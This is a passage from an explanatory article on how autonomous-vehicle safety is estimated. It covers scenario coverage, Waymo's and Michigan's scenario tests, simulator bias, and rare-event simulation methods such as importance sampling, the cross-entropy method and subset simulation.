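In one example, Hauer and colleagues have 50,000 highway scenarios of 45 types. That is enough to conclude with 99 per cent confidence that no type with a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 is missing. At one scenario per mile, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week could still meet a missing type nearly 400 times a week. Ruling out types ten times rarer would take about 513,000 scenarios. The 99 per cent confidence applies to each type separately, so if there were 100 types with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, the chance that at least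 one was missing from 50,000 scenarios would be about 49 per cent.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the same method to highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They used a neural network to sort the traffic into categories and varied the number of categories available to it. They describe a trade-off between how well the categories fit the traffic and how much data is needed before the list counts as complete.

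de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, used the same recordings to test several measures of coverage. The recordings contain over 40,000 km of driving at six locations, from which they extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories, such as a vehicle cutting in. One measure checks whether each category includes examples with each of 18 tags, such as a truck nearby or a vehicle braking. Every combination had at least 10 examples, so coverage was 100 per cent by that standard. It fell below 100 per cent when they required 100 examples, because manoeuvres such as merging between two vehicles were uncommon. None of the tags describes weather or light, so a perfect score is compatible with no driving in the rain.

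Another measure is the share of recorded time in which the car was in at least one of the listed scenarios. This was about 75 per cent, but de Gelder and colleagues note that adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise it to 100. That increase would require no new data. These measures help engineers find gaps they can already describe, but as Roßberg and colleagues point out, tags can't be used to find scenarios that nobody thought to tag.

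An earlier measure from 2019 estimates the error in a probability distribution fitted to the driving data. De Gelder and colleagues consider it a disadvantage that this measure can never reach 100 per cent, but for unseen situations that limit seems to make the score less misleading. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, found that practitioners still have no reliable way to tell whether their scenarios are comprehensive and realistic enough.

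### When the future differs from the log

Good–Turing estimation and the coupon-collector model both assume that scenarios are independent and that future traffic will resemble past traffic. Independence fails when several cars record the same event. If five cars meet the same flood, the log contains five records of a kind of surprise that occurred once. Suppose this happened with 60 kinds in the log of 10,000 surprises. Counting each event once would raise the number of kinds seen once from 40 to 100, and the estimated unseen mass from 0.4 to about 1 per cent.

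A new city can make a much larger difference. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios common in mountains. Customs differ too. Koopman's examples from Pittsburgh include chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces, and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left in front of oncoming traffic as the light turns green. If local situations like these make up 2 per cent of surprises in the new city, the unseen mass there is about 2.4 per cent, six times the estimate from the old log, and more driving in the old city can't remove the extra 2 per cent.

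The company can instead make a new estimate from supervised driving in the new city, by counting the kinds of surprise that have appeared there exactly once and are absent from the old log. If there are 15 of these in the first 1,000 surprises, an estimated 1.5 per cent or so of surprises in the new city are of kinds not yet seen in either place.

A log that runs from April to September may contain no snow. It may also lack ordinary things at unusual times of year, such as Koopman's example of an ice cream truck in winter. Engineers can test for seasonal change by making an estimate at the end of August and comparing it with the share of September's surprises that are new. If they predicted 0.4 per cent and found 1.2 per cent, the summer's driving didn't represent the autumn's. A good match in September would still provide little evidence about January.

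A new road rule causes a different problem, because it can change what a car should do without changing what its sensors detect. Suppose a city bans right turns on red after the cars have already met 5,000 red lights there. None of the methods above would count a red light as unseen, but a car still following the old rule could break the law whenever its route turns right at one. Since the city will announce when the ban begins, engineers can treat red lights after that date as a new kind of situation with no examples. They would then have to test the turn again from the beginning.

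## Scenario tests and the accuracy of the simulator

Waiting for cars to encounter enough floods, school buses or red-light runners on public roads is slow and sometimes dangerous. Developers therefore use scenario-based testing, in which they stage many situations themselves, mostly in simulators. A scenario describes a traffic situation with parameters, such as speeds and distances, that engineers can vary.

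### From a description to a test

Engineers turn a description into a test in stages. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists four levels of scenario. A functional scenario is in ordinary language, such as "another car changes lane just in front of the automated car". An abstract scenario puts this into a computer-readable form. A logical scenario adds parameters and their ranges, for example a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a closing speed of up to 10 metres per second. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value, so engineers can run it as a test.

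The same logical scenario includes both easy tests and very hard ones. If the gap is 20 metres and the closing speed is 6 metres per second, the automated car has to brake at only about 0.9 m/s² to avoid a collision. If the gap is 5 metres and the closing speed is 8 metres per second, it has to brake at 6.4 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

Engineers can't test every combination of scenario parameters. Ten parameters with ten values each would give 10 billion tests, so engineers choose cases they think are representative. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car pulling out of a driveway. Waymo's engineers assume it makes little difference whether the road has two or five lanes in that direction, because the conflict happens in the nearest one. They vary the parked cars that block the view,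 because these may matter a great deal.

### From test results to a crash rate

To estimate risk, engineers apply the earlier calculation for school buses to each scenario and add up the results:

crash rate = Σ *f*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is the number of times the car meets scenario *i* per million miles, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that it crashes when it does. Suppose engineers count three scenarios in 4 million miles of driving logs and estimate the crash probabilities in a simulator:

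| Scenario | Times seen in the logs | Encounters per million miles (95 per cent interval) | Crash probability | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in | 8,000 | 2,000 (1,956 to 2,044) | 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car | 80 | 20 (16 to 25) | 1 in 500 | 0.04 (0.03 to 0.05) |
| Car runs a red light at high speed | 2 | 0.5 (0.06 to 1.8) | 1 in 5 | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.36) |

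The three scenarios together cause an estimated 0.16 crashes per million miles. Adding the low ends of their ranges gives 0.06, and adding the high ends gives 0.43. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the red-light runners, who appear only twice in the logs. Simulating them another million times would improve the estimate of the crash probability, but not the estimate of how often they occur. That requires more data from the road. The total also excludes any scenario that isn't on the list.

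The crash probability *p*ᵢ has to be an average over the concrete cases, weighted by how often each occurs on the road. If engineers mostly test cut-ins with very small gaps, the car will crash in a larger share of tests than of cut-ins in traffic. They can correct for this by reweighting the results, which is the basis of importance sampling.

A pass rate therefore doesn't measure risk unless it is combined with how often each scenario occurs on the road. Suppose a company runs 100 typical tests of each of the three scenarios on two cars, and each car passes 294 of the 300. The first car fails six red-light tests, and the second fails six cut-in tests. Both have a pass rate of 98 per cent, but at these failure rates the first would have 0.03 crashes per million miles and the second would have 120. The company could also raise either car's pass rate to 99.4 per cent by adding 700 tests that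 the car easily passes.

### Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver

Before Waymo began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it tested its software in more than 13,000 simulated scenarios in which another road user does something surprising. Pedestrians or cyclists were involved in 48 per cent of them and vehicles in the rest. Most scenarios used sensor data recorded on a test track, where Waymo staged the situations safely with drivers and dummies. Engineers could then change the other vehicles' positions or speeds in the simulator to make a collision more likely.

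Waymo compared its software with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. The model's response time comes from data on human drivers and depends on how quickly the surprise develops. Waymo makes the response faster when the danger involves a pedestrian or cyclist. The model then brakes, swerves left or swerves right, and Waymo uses whichever gives the best result. No real driver is always this attentive or always chooses the best manoeuvre, so the model is harder to beat than the average human driver.

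The company sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and road user. In each group, the software had to have no more collisions than the model and no more crashes likely to cause serious injury. Kusano and colleagues report that it passed, but do not give the number of collisions in each group.

Checking each group separately makes it harder for good results with cars to hide bad results with pedestrians. But the groups contain about 370 scenarios on average, so the software could pass a group while failing one of its scenarios every time. Waymo didn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur, because it wanted to test competence, not estimate a crash rate. Passing therefore doesn't show how often the car would crash in service.

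The tests also covered only dangerous situations that someone else creates. A car that drives past a stopped school bus creates the danger itself, so a car that makes this mistake could still have scored perfectly. Waymo uses other methods for such cases, including re-simulating recorded drives with new software.

Waymo checked its collection of scenarios against 419 simulated collisions based on road tests in which a safety driver had taken over. The collection did not cover 106 of them, or 25 per cent. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers had not included. Waymo added scenarios, which was the purpose of the check, but a quarter is a large share for a company that had tested on roads for over ten years.

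The attentive-driver model has also been used to judge performance in fatal crashes. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) simulated 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes, with either Waymo's software or the model as the driver who had to respond. According to Waymo, its software prevented 12 of the collisions and the model 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent and the model by 84 per cent. A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be due to chance, although the software also had the lower injury risk in every simulated event.

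### The Michigan assessment

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2025) tested both how a driving system handles chosen situations and how often it would crash overall. They used a simulated copy of the university's Mcity test track to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source system that they acknowledge may not match commercial ones such as Waymo's.

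The first part resembled a driving test, with 14 scenarios. For cut-ins, the researchers extracted 11,701 real examples from recorded traffic, looked at how hard the human drivers had braked, and sorted the combinations of gap and speed into five levels of risk. A high-risk case required harder braking than 99 per cent of the drivers had used, and an infeasible case required harder braking than any of them had used. The researchers left out trivial and infeasible cases and ran each of the others three times. A single collision in any run meant failing the scenario.

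Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. It crashed in all 51 cases in which an oncoming car drifted into its lane, and in 26 of 33 cases in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. One of those pedestrians was 14.7 metres away at the start, which the researchers classified as low risk, but the car braked late and never harder than 2.5 m/s².

The revised version of *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) again reported 6 passes out of 14, but not the same six. Autoware passed all 36 cut-in cases, after failing 14 of 46 in the earlier version. It failed at turning left across traffic and at joining a roundabout, both of which it had previously passed. A comparison of the scores alone would have missed these changes, although this was not an exact repeat because some of the test cases had changed.

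The second part estimated a crash rate. The researchers simulated traffic with drivers who behaved like those in recordings, rather than choosing situations one by one, and Autoware drove about 3,500 laps in this traffic. The researchers made dangerous manoeuvres more common and corrected for this afterwards. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, define the result as the probability of a crash averaged over the natural distribution of traffic. This is the same as multiplying each situation's frequency by its crash probability and adding up the products, except that the simulated traffic supplies the frequencies.

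The estimate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3 per million. As a check, the researchers measured the crash rate of the simulated human drivers, which was 2.93 per million miles. The mix of crash types also resembled that in Ann Arbor. This is good evidence that the simulator reproduces crashes between human drivers, but it doesn't show how people would behave around an automated car that stops unexpectedly.

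The researchers also gave Autoware the exact positions of everything around it, so the crash rate excludes crashes caused by failing to see or recognise something. Neither limitation casts much doubt on the conclusion that Autoware was far more dangerous than human drivers, which would be wrong only if the simulated crash rate were a thousand times too high. But for a car that crashes about as often as people do, an error of 20 per cent could change whether it is judged safer than a human driver.

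The simulated traffic also exposed faults the researchers had not been looking for. In one small roundabout, Autoware stopped and remained stopped when another car entered at a particular position relative to it. The researchers reported the fault to the developers, who fixed it.

Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software on the real track in two scenarios, using a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms. The Tesla passed all ten tests. They intended this only as a demonstration, and ten passes can rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent for tests of that kind.

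### When to stop testing

A developer can keep adding scenarios indefinitely. Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario testing has no sound rule for when to stop. The usual rule is to reach some level of coverage, but even full coverage doesn't measure how likely the car is to crash. They propose estimating the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from actual use, and stopping when the remaining risk is acceptable.

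They also question the assumption that testing chosen scenarios always improves safety more than ordinary driving does. Suppose a company divides 10,000 tests equally among 100 logical scenarios, and the car has a fault that makes it fail in 1 of every 500 cases of one scenario. With 100 tests of that scenario, the company has an 18 per cent chance of finding the fault, however common the scenario is.

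If the company instead draws its 10,000 tests at random from normal traffic, its chance of finding the fault depends on how common the scenario is. The chance is 0.2 per cent if the scenario makes up 1 in 10,000 situations and 98 per cent if it makes up a fifth of them. Fixing the fault in the common scenario would also prevent 2,000 times as many failures. Testing every scenario equally often is better at finding faults in rare situations, but those faults matter most when their consequences are severe, and the calculation treats every failure as equally bad.

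Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) make a different criticism in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*: many tests give misleading verdicts. A test can reject a good car by putting it in a situation it physically cannot escape, or accept a bad one by being too easy. For example, if a car approaches a green light at a speed that lets it drive straight through, nobody can tell whether it obeyed the light or ignored it.

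The Michigan researchers avoided impossible tests by leaving out cases that required harder braking than any recorded driver had used. Li and colleagues would instead base the limit on what the tested car is designed to do. Their approach is a fairer way to diagnose software faults, but it could leave out crashes caused by weak brakes. In one Michigan case, avoiding a car that was turning left required braking at more than 4.3 m/s², but Autoware reached only 3, and a person in the other car would be hurt whether that limit came from the software or from its specification.

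Li and colleagues' more serious objection is to what engineers infer from a pass. Engineers usually assume that a car that passes a hard test will also pass easier versions, and that a car that completes a manoeuvre would also complete it starting from any point along the way. Most of the eight open autopilots tested violated these assumptions. If a car can avoid a pedestrian at 10 metres but hit one at 15, engineers need to test the whole range, not just the hardest cases. Kusano and colleagues say that exhaustive testing could require hundreds or thousands of times as many scenarios.

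### Why more runs don't correct the simulator

Simulator fidelity is how closely results in simulation match what the system would do in reality. Low fidelity can come from the sensor data, if simulated rain affects the cameras differently from real rain, or from the simulated people, if they give way more readily than real drivers do. The total error has two parts:

simulated estimate − true road rate = (simulated estimate − simulator's own rate) + (simulator's own rate − true road rate)

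The first part is sampling error, which arises because engineers run a limited number of tests. The second is the simulator's bias. Suppose a car fails 3 times per thousand encounters on the road, but its failure rate in the simulator is 2 per thousand. The estimate would typically change with the number of runs as follows:

| Simulated encounters | 95 per cent interval for failures per thousand | True road rate |
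|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.1 to 2.9 | 3 |
| 1 million | 1.9 to 2.1 | 3 |
| 100 million | 1.99 to 2.01 | 3 |

More runs make the estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to 3. Waymo measured the random variation in its simulator by running the collision-avoidance tests about ten times with the same software. The collision results in its scenario groups usually changed by less than 1.5 per cent. This shows that the simulator is consistent, but a badly biased simulator could also give consistent results.

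### Comparing simulated and real tests

Engineers can estimate the bias by running the same concrete scenarios with the same software in the simulator and on a track. Suppose they run 200 such pairs of tests, and the car fails both tests in 12 pairs, only the simulator test in 3 and only the track test in 8. The failure rate is 7.5 per cent in the simulator and 10 per cent on the track, so the estimated bias is −2.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about −5.7 to +0.7.

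Pairing makes the estimate more precise because each scenario is equally difficult in both settings. If the engineers had obtained the same failure rates from two unrelated sets of 200 scenarios, the interval would have been about 70 per cent wider. The pairs whose results differ also show engineers where to look for the simulator's errors.

Zhao and colleagues work through an example in which the road and simulated tests are comparable but unpaired. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4 per cent, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25 per cent. They want to be 95 per cent confident that the two rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points, but the data support only 83 per cent confidence. Doubling the simulated tests raises this to 91 per cent. Extra simulation can't reduce most of the remaining uncertainty, because it comes from the 500 road scenarios.

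In the example, the developer then improves the simulator and gets 58 near misses in 2,000 tests, which is close enough to the road results to pass. But the comparison still uses the original 500 road scenarios. If the developer adjusted the simulator to fit those results, the match would be weak evidence that the simulator also fits other road scenarios, and new road tests would be more convincing.

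With the improved simulator, the developer runs 50,000 tests and finds a near-miss rate of 2.83 per cent. After allowing for the permitted 2-point bias, Zhao and colleagues calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval of 0.7 to 5.0 per cent for the rate on the road. But the 500 road scenarios alone give a narrower 90 per cent interval, about 2.1 to 4.7 per cent. In this example, the simulation therefore adds nothing to the estimate of the overall rate. A much smaller limit on the bias would help, but establishing it requires more road tests.

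The comparison becomes much harder when failures are rare. If the car fails in 1 of every 10,000 road encounters, 500 road tests have a 95 per cent chance of containing no failures. A simulator in which the car can never fail would match that result. The developer would need about 170,000 encounters to see even 17 failures on the road, and nobody should try to collect that many failures if they kill people.

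Engineers can make failures more common by staging harder tests on a track, but only if a collision would be harmless. Before launching each new driverless service, Waymo ran about 70 scenarios both in the simulator and on a track with the same software, using soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists on the track. It required at least as many collisions in the simulator as on the track. This is sensible because a collision that happens only in the simulator is much less dangerous than one that happens only on the track. But the totals can match even if the collisions happen in different scenarios.

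Even if the simulator and the track agreed in all 70 scenarios, by the rule of three they could still disagree in up to about 4 per cent of similar ones. At that rate, they would disagree in more than 500 of the 13,000. The dummies also provide no direct evidence about collisions between vehicles, which made up about half of Waymo's scenarios.

Reconstructed crashes don't fill this gap, because they show what happened to the human drivers and provide no real outcome to compare with the simulated outcome for Waymo's software. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways of reducing road testing and concluded that none could fully replace it.

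### Simulators that generate their own worlds

Engineers can build simulated scenes by hand or from recordings. They can now also use world models, which are neural networks trained on recordings to predict how a scene will develop and generate the data the car's sensors would collect. In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's system for generating interactive scenes. According to the announcement, the model produces data for both cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with lasers, and engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the other road users. Waymo's examples included a tornado and an elephant on the road.

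A system like this helps engineers find failures by testing the car in situations it has never met. But they still need *f*ᵢ from the road, and the rarest situations may never have been recorded. If they let the model generate traffic freely, the frequencies depend on its training data and how well it has learned from it. An event that happens once in 100 million miles may be missing from that data, or the model may generate it far too often or never.

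Simulated sensor data need a separate check because generated scenes that look convincing to people can still affect the car's software differently from real ones. Kusano and colleagues wrote in 2022 that anyone relying heavily on synthetic scenarios should validate the simulated sensor data. Waymo's announcement did not compare failure rates in generated and real scenes. Liu and colleagues think world models could make simulated traffic and sensor data more realistic, but say more research is needed to close the gap with reality.

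Waymo could test its simulator's accuracy with the closed freeway lane that its cars entered in May 2026, because it knows which software failed and what the sensors recorded. Engineers could generate similar closures with a world model not trained on those recordings and see whether the same software fails as often as it did on the road. They would also have to include closures that the cars handled correctly, because a simulator that made every construction zone look confusing would reproduce the failures too.

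## Estimating very small failure probabilities by simulation

Even an accurate simulator seldom produces a failure if the car is good and the simulated traffic is ordinary. The simplest way to estimate a failure probability, plain Monte Carlo simulation, is to draw scenarios at random with the frequencies they have on the road and count the share that end in failure. If the true probability is *p* per run and engineers make *N* runs, the standard error as a share of *p* is

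√((1 − *p*) / (*Np*))

For small *p*, achieving a relative error of ε therefore requires about 1/(*p*ε²) runs. If the car fails in 1 of every 10 million runs, a relative error of 10 per cent requires a billion runs, which would include about 100 failures. If each run simulates ten seconds of driving, one computer simulating in real time would need more than 300 years. A thousand computers would need about four months, and the company would probably have changed the software by then.

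Several methods need far fewer runs because they make failures more common in the simulator and then correct the estimate to account for this. They reduce only sampling error, so a biased simulator still gives a biased estimate.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a very close cut-in occurs in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary runs. An engineer can instead include one in half of the runs and count each resulting crash as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002 of a crash. If 10,000 runs include 5,000 very close cut-ins and 50 of these end in a crash, the estimated probability of such a crash in an ordinary run is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000.

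This is importance sampling. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* in ordinary traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the tests. Let *I*(*x*) be 1 if the car fails in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is

*p* = Σ *I*(*x*) × *P*(*x*) = Σ *I*(*x*) × (*P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)) × *q*(*x*)

The second sum is the average value of *I*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) when the scenarios come from *q*. An engineer can therefore draw *n* scenarios from *q*, give each failure the weight *w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and divide the total weight by *n*. The estimate is right on average as long as *q* can produce every failure that ordinary traffic can.

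The best possible *q* would produce only failures, in the same proportions as they occur on the road. Every weight would then equal *p*, and a single run would give the exact answer. But Corso and colleagues point out that nobody can build this distribution in practice, because doing so requires knowing *p*.

A normal variable shows how much a good approximation can save. Let *X* be the error in a car's measurement of another vehicle's speed, in units that give it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose the car fails when *X* exceeds 5. The probability of this is about 2.87 × 10^(−7), so plain simulation needs about 350 million runs for a 10 per cent error. If the engineer moves the mean to 5, about half the runs fail, and the weight is

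*w*(*x*) = e^(−*x*²/2) / e^(−(*x*−5)²/2) = e^(12.5 − 5*x*)

A failure at *x* = 5 counts as 3.7 millionths of a failure, and one at *x* = 6 as 25 billionths. The relative error after *n* runs is √(5.68/*n*), so about 570 runs are enough for a 10 per cent error, roughly 600,000 times fewer than with plain simulation.

### When the sampler misses a kind of failure

Suppose the car also fails when *X* is below −4.5. The true failure probability rises to 3.68 × 10^(−6), about 13 times the earlier figure. A sampler centred on 5 would detect these new failures only if it drew a value at least 9.5 standard deviations below its mean, which has a chance of about 1 in 10^21 per run. The engineer's 570 runs would almost certainly give the earlier figure again, with the same reported error of about 10 per cent. More runs would reduce the reported error but almost certainly leave the estimate wrong.

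This estimate is still right on average, because a single failure at −4.5 would have a weight of about 10^15, enough to make up for all the runs that missed it. In practice, nobody could make enough runs to see such a failure.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general version of this result. They consider failures above γ or below −*k*γ, with *k* between 0 and 3, and a sampler centred on γ. As γ increases, the true relative error grows exponentially. The relative error estimated from the runs very probably grows much more slowly, so it does not reveal the problem.

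Centring half of the runs on 5 and half on −4.5 would fix the example, but only because we know where both kinds of failure are. An engineer who doesn't know can draw some of the runs from ordinary traffic as a precaution, a method called a defensive mixture. If half of the runs come from ordinary traffic, *q*(*x*) is at least half of *P*(*x*), so no weight can exceed 2.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this limit on the weights to derive an upper bound on the failure probability. The bound is valid even if the sampler has missed something. But with half of the runs ordinary, the 95 per cent bound can't be lower than about 17/*N*, even if no run fails. Ruling out a failure probability of 1 in 10 million would therefore take about 170 million runs, whereas the rule of three needs 30 million failure-free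 runs of plain simulation. The bound is more useful when failures are less rare. In a simulated braking test, the gap between the bound and the true probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, compared with 1/√*N* for plain simulation.

Arief and colleagues instead assume that if a scenario causes a failure, every scenario that is at least as severe in all respects causes one too. This lets them train a neural network to mark out a region that contains every failure, and then estimate the probability of the whole region, which can't be lower than the failure probability. Real software may not satisfy this assumption. Most of the autopilots that Li and colleagues tested violated a similar one, that a car that passes a hard test will also pass easier ones.

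### The cross-entropy method

Engineers usually don't know in advance where to centre the sampler. The cross-entropy method finds a suitable distribution by gradually raising the level of danger. It needs a score for how dangerous each run was, such as the shortest time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if they kept moving as they were. Engineers then repeat four steps:

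1. Run the simulator with scenarios from the current sampling distribution.
2. Keep the most dangerous runs, typically between 1 and 20 per cent of them. If more runs than that are failures, keep all the failures.
3. Give each of these runs its importance weight, *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).
4. Adjust the sampling distribution to fit the weighted runs as closely as possible.

Once the distribution produces plenty of failures, they draw a new set of runs from it and use these to calculate the importance-sampling estimate. The method is named after the measure of mismatch that step 4 minimises.

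In the first normal example, where the car fails only above 5, engineers could use *X* itself as the score and keep the top tenth. With enough runs to make random error negligible, the sampling mean would reach the failures in three rounds and settle just above 5 in the fourth:

| Round | Sampling mean | Lowest value kept | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
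| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 5 | 5.19 |

If the car also fails below −4.5, a single bell curve can't be centred on both kinds of failure. Arief and colleagues warn that the method is efficient only if the chosen family of distributions is flexible enough to cover every important region and the search finds them all.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, which doesn't require a family of distributions, treats a failure as the last in a series of increasingly dangerous events, each fairly common once the previous one has happened. If there are seven events, each with a probability of one tenth given the one before, the failure probability is 0.1^7, or 1 in 10 million.

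Engineers could begin with 1,000 ordinary runs and keep the 100 most dangerous. The mildest of these sets the first danger level. They then make small random changes to copies of the 100 scenarios and accept a change only if the new run still reaches that level. They also reject some changes that make a scenario less common on the road, so that the new runs resemble ordinary runs that happen to be this dangerous. When they have 1,000 runs again, they keep the 100 most dangerous and repeat the process. If about a tenth of the runs in the seventh set are failures, after six rounds of selection, the estimated failure probability is 0.1^6 × 0.1, or 10^-7.

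The seven sets take about 6,400 runs altogether. If the runs within each set were independent, the relative error would be about 25 per cent, and reducing it to 10 per cent would take about 40,000 runs instead of a billion. The real error is larger because many runs are altered copies of the same few scenarios.

The first round can miss an entire kind of failure. Suppose half of all failures involve a pedestrian stepping into the road, but such scenes make up 1 in 1,000 of the runs above the first danger level. There is a 90 per cent chance that none of the 100 runs kept includes such a scene, and the final estimate would then be about half the true value. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) concludes that methods of this type and the cross-entropy method can both underestimate the probability without warning, even when a scenario that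 causes a failure would still cause one if made more severe.

Both methods also need a score that rises before the failure. A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus may never come close to hitting anything, so engineers who ranked runs by time to collision would have no reason to keep the runs leading up to the violation.

### The curse of rarity

A simulated drive involves many more variables than the normal-distribution example, since several drivers each make a series of decisions. Engineers can train a neural network to decide when one of the drivers should do something dangerous, but the rarity of the events makes training difficult too. Liu and Feng express this "curse of rarity" as a theorem.

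During training, a computer adjusts a network's parameters using a gradient, which indicates how changing each parameter would affect the network's performance. It estimates the gradient by averaging over a batch of examples. Let *Y* be the gradient for one parameter from one example, and *B* the set of safety-critical examples. Liu and Feng compare the ordinary average with a filtered one, which replaces *Y* with zero for every example outside *B*. They assume that the examples outside *B* contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that *Y*² is on average as large for critical examples as for all examples.

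The two averages then have the same expected value, but the variance of the ordinary one is at least 10^*r* times as large, where *r* = −log₁₀ *P*(*B*). The proof is short. If μ is the expected gradient, the variance of the filtered gradient from a single example is

*P*(*B*) × E[*Y*²] − μ² ≤ *P*(*B*) × (E[*Y*²] − μ²)

The right-hand side is *P*(*B*) times the ordinary variance. Averaging over a batch divides both variances by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change.

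If one example in a million is critical, then *r* is 6, and including the ordinary driving makes the variance at least a million times larger. A car therefore gets harder to improve as it gets safer, because it provides fewer critical examples. The factor is 1/*P*(*B*), which Liu and Feng describe as exponential growth with rarity only because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. The amount of plain simulation needed grows in the same way.

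Liu and Feng consider the second assumption most plausible at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random. Once a network has learned to handle ordinary traffic, its gradients there may be close to zero, and filtering them out would help much less. Filtering also can't create critical examples, so developers still have to find or generate them. If a batch of 1,000 examples contains no critical ones, the filtered gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from that batch.

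### How much faster these methods are in driving tests

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used the cross-entropy method to test two neural-network drivers on a simulated 2 km stretch of Californian highway. The researchers modelled the behaviour of the five other vehicles on the road on public traffic recordings. The sampler could change about 500 variables, including the vehicles' starting positions and speeds and 404 parameters of the network that imitated human drivers. The researchers estimated the probability of a very short time to collision, not the probability of a crash.

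For the first driver, which used lidar but no cameras, 1.3 million plain runs gave a reference estimate of 12.4 dangerous events per million runs, with a standard error of 3.1. The cross-entropy sampler gave 19.8 with a standard error of 8.9 from 100,000 runs, while the same number of plain runs gave 20 with a standard error of 14.1. But the researchers had used another 500,000 runs to find the sampler. If they had used all 600,000 for plain simulation, the standard error would have been about 4.5, so in this case plain simulation would have given a more precise estimate from the same total number of runs.

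The method did better with the second driver, which also used camera images. The researchers used 20,000 runs to find a sampler, and 50,000 more runs with it gave a standard error of 18 per million, compared with 46 per million for 50,000 runs of plain simulation. Overall, they report that the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation.

Changing many variables at once makes the weights vary widely. If a run includes 100 changed actions, its weight is the product of 100 ratios. Suppose the ratios are independent, and each has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1.1. The weight then also has a mean of 1, but its mean square is 1.1^100, or almost 14,000, so a few runs with enormous weights can dominate the estimate.

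Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoided this by changing the behaviour of surrounding vehicles as little as possible. For each nearby vehicle, they multiplied how often human drivers make each manoeuvre by the chance that it would cause a crash, then added up the results. At any moment, only the vehicle with the highest total could drive more dangerously than usual. This altered less than 2 per cent of the manoeuvres around the tested car. They treated the car's software as unknown, so they estimated the chance of a crash using a simple model, called a surrogate, in place of the software.

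Two years later, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose how likely a dangerous manoeuvre should be, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The "dense" version discards the non-critical moments and joins up the rest, following the curse-of-rarity theorem. In one comparison, a network learned to cause crashes when the researchers discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps, but not when they trained it on all the data.

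Both studies counted how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent:

| Test | Plain simulation | Accelerated method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, rule-based car (2021) | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 times |
| Simulated highway, car trained by reinforcement learning (2021) | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 times |
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test (2023) | 190 million | 91,000 | about 2,100 times |
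| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test (2023) | 1.7 million | 1,800 | about 940 times |
| Real car on a highway test track (2023) | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track (2023) | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

For the two-lane highway, the 2023 study also made 234 million plain runs as a reference. The crash probability was 1.58 in 10 million, which implies about 37 crashes and a standard error of about 16 per cent. In the accelerated traffic, the car crashed in about 1 in 300 runs. After weighting, the overall crash rate and the rate for each type of crash agreed with the reference within the precision of the estimates.

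Comparison with the plain runs also revealed a faulty version of the method. When the network learned only from the traffic it was currently generating, crashes became more frequent during training, but the estimated crash rate was too low. Without the plain runs, an engineer might have taken the extra crashes as a sign of success.

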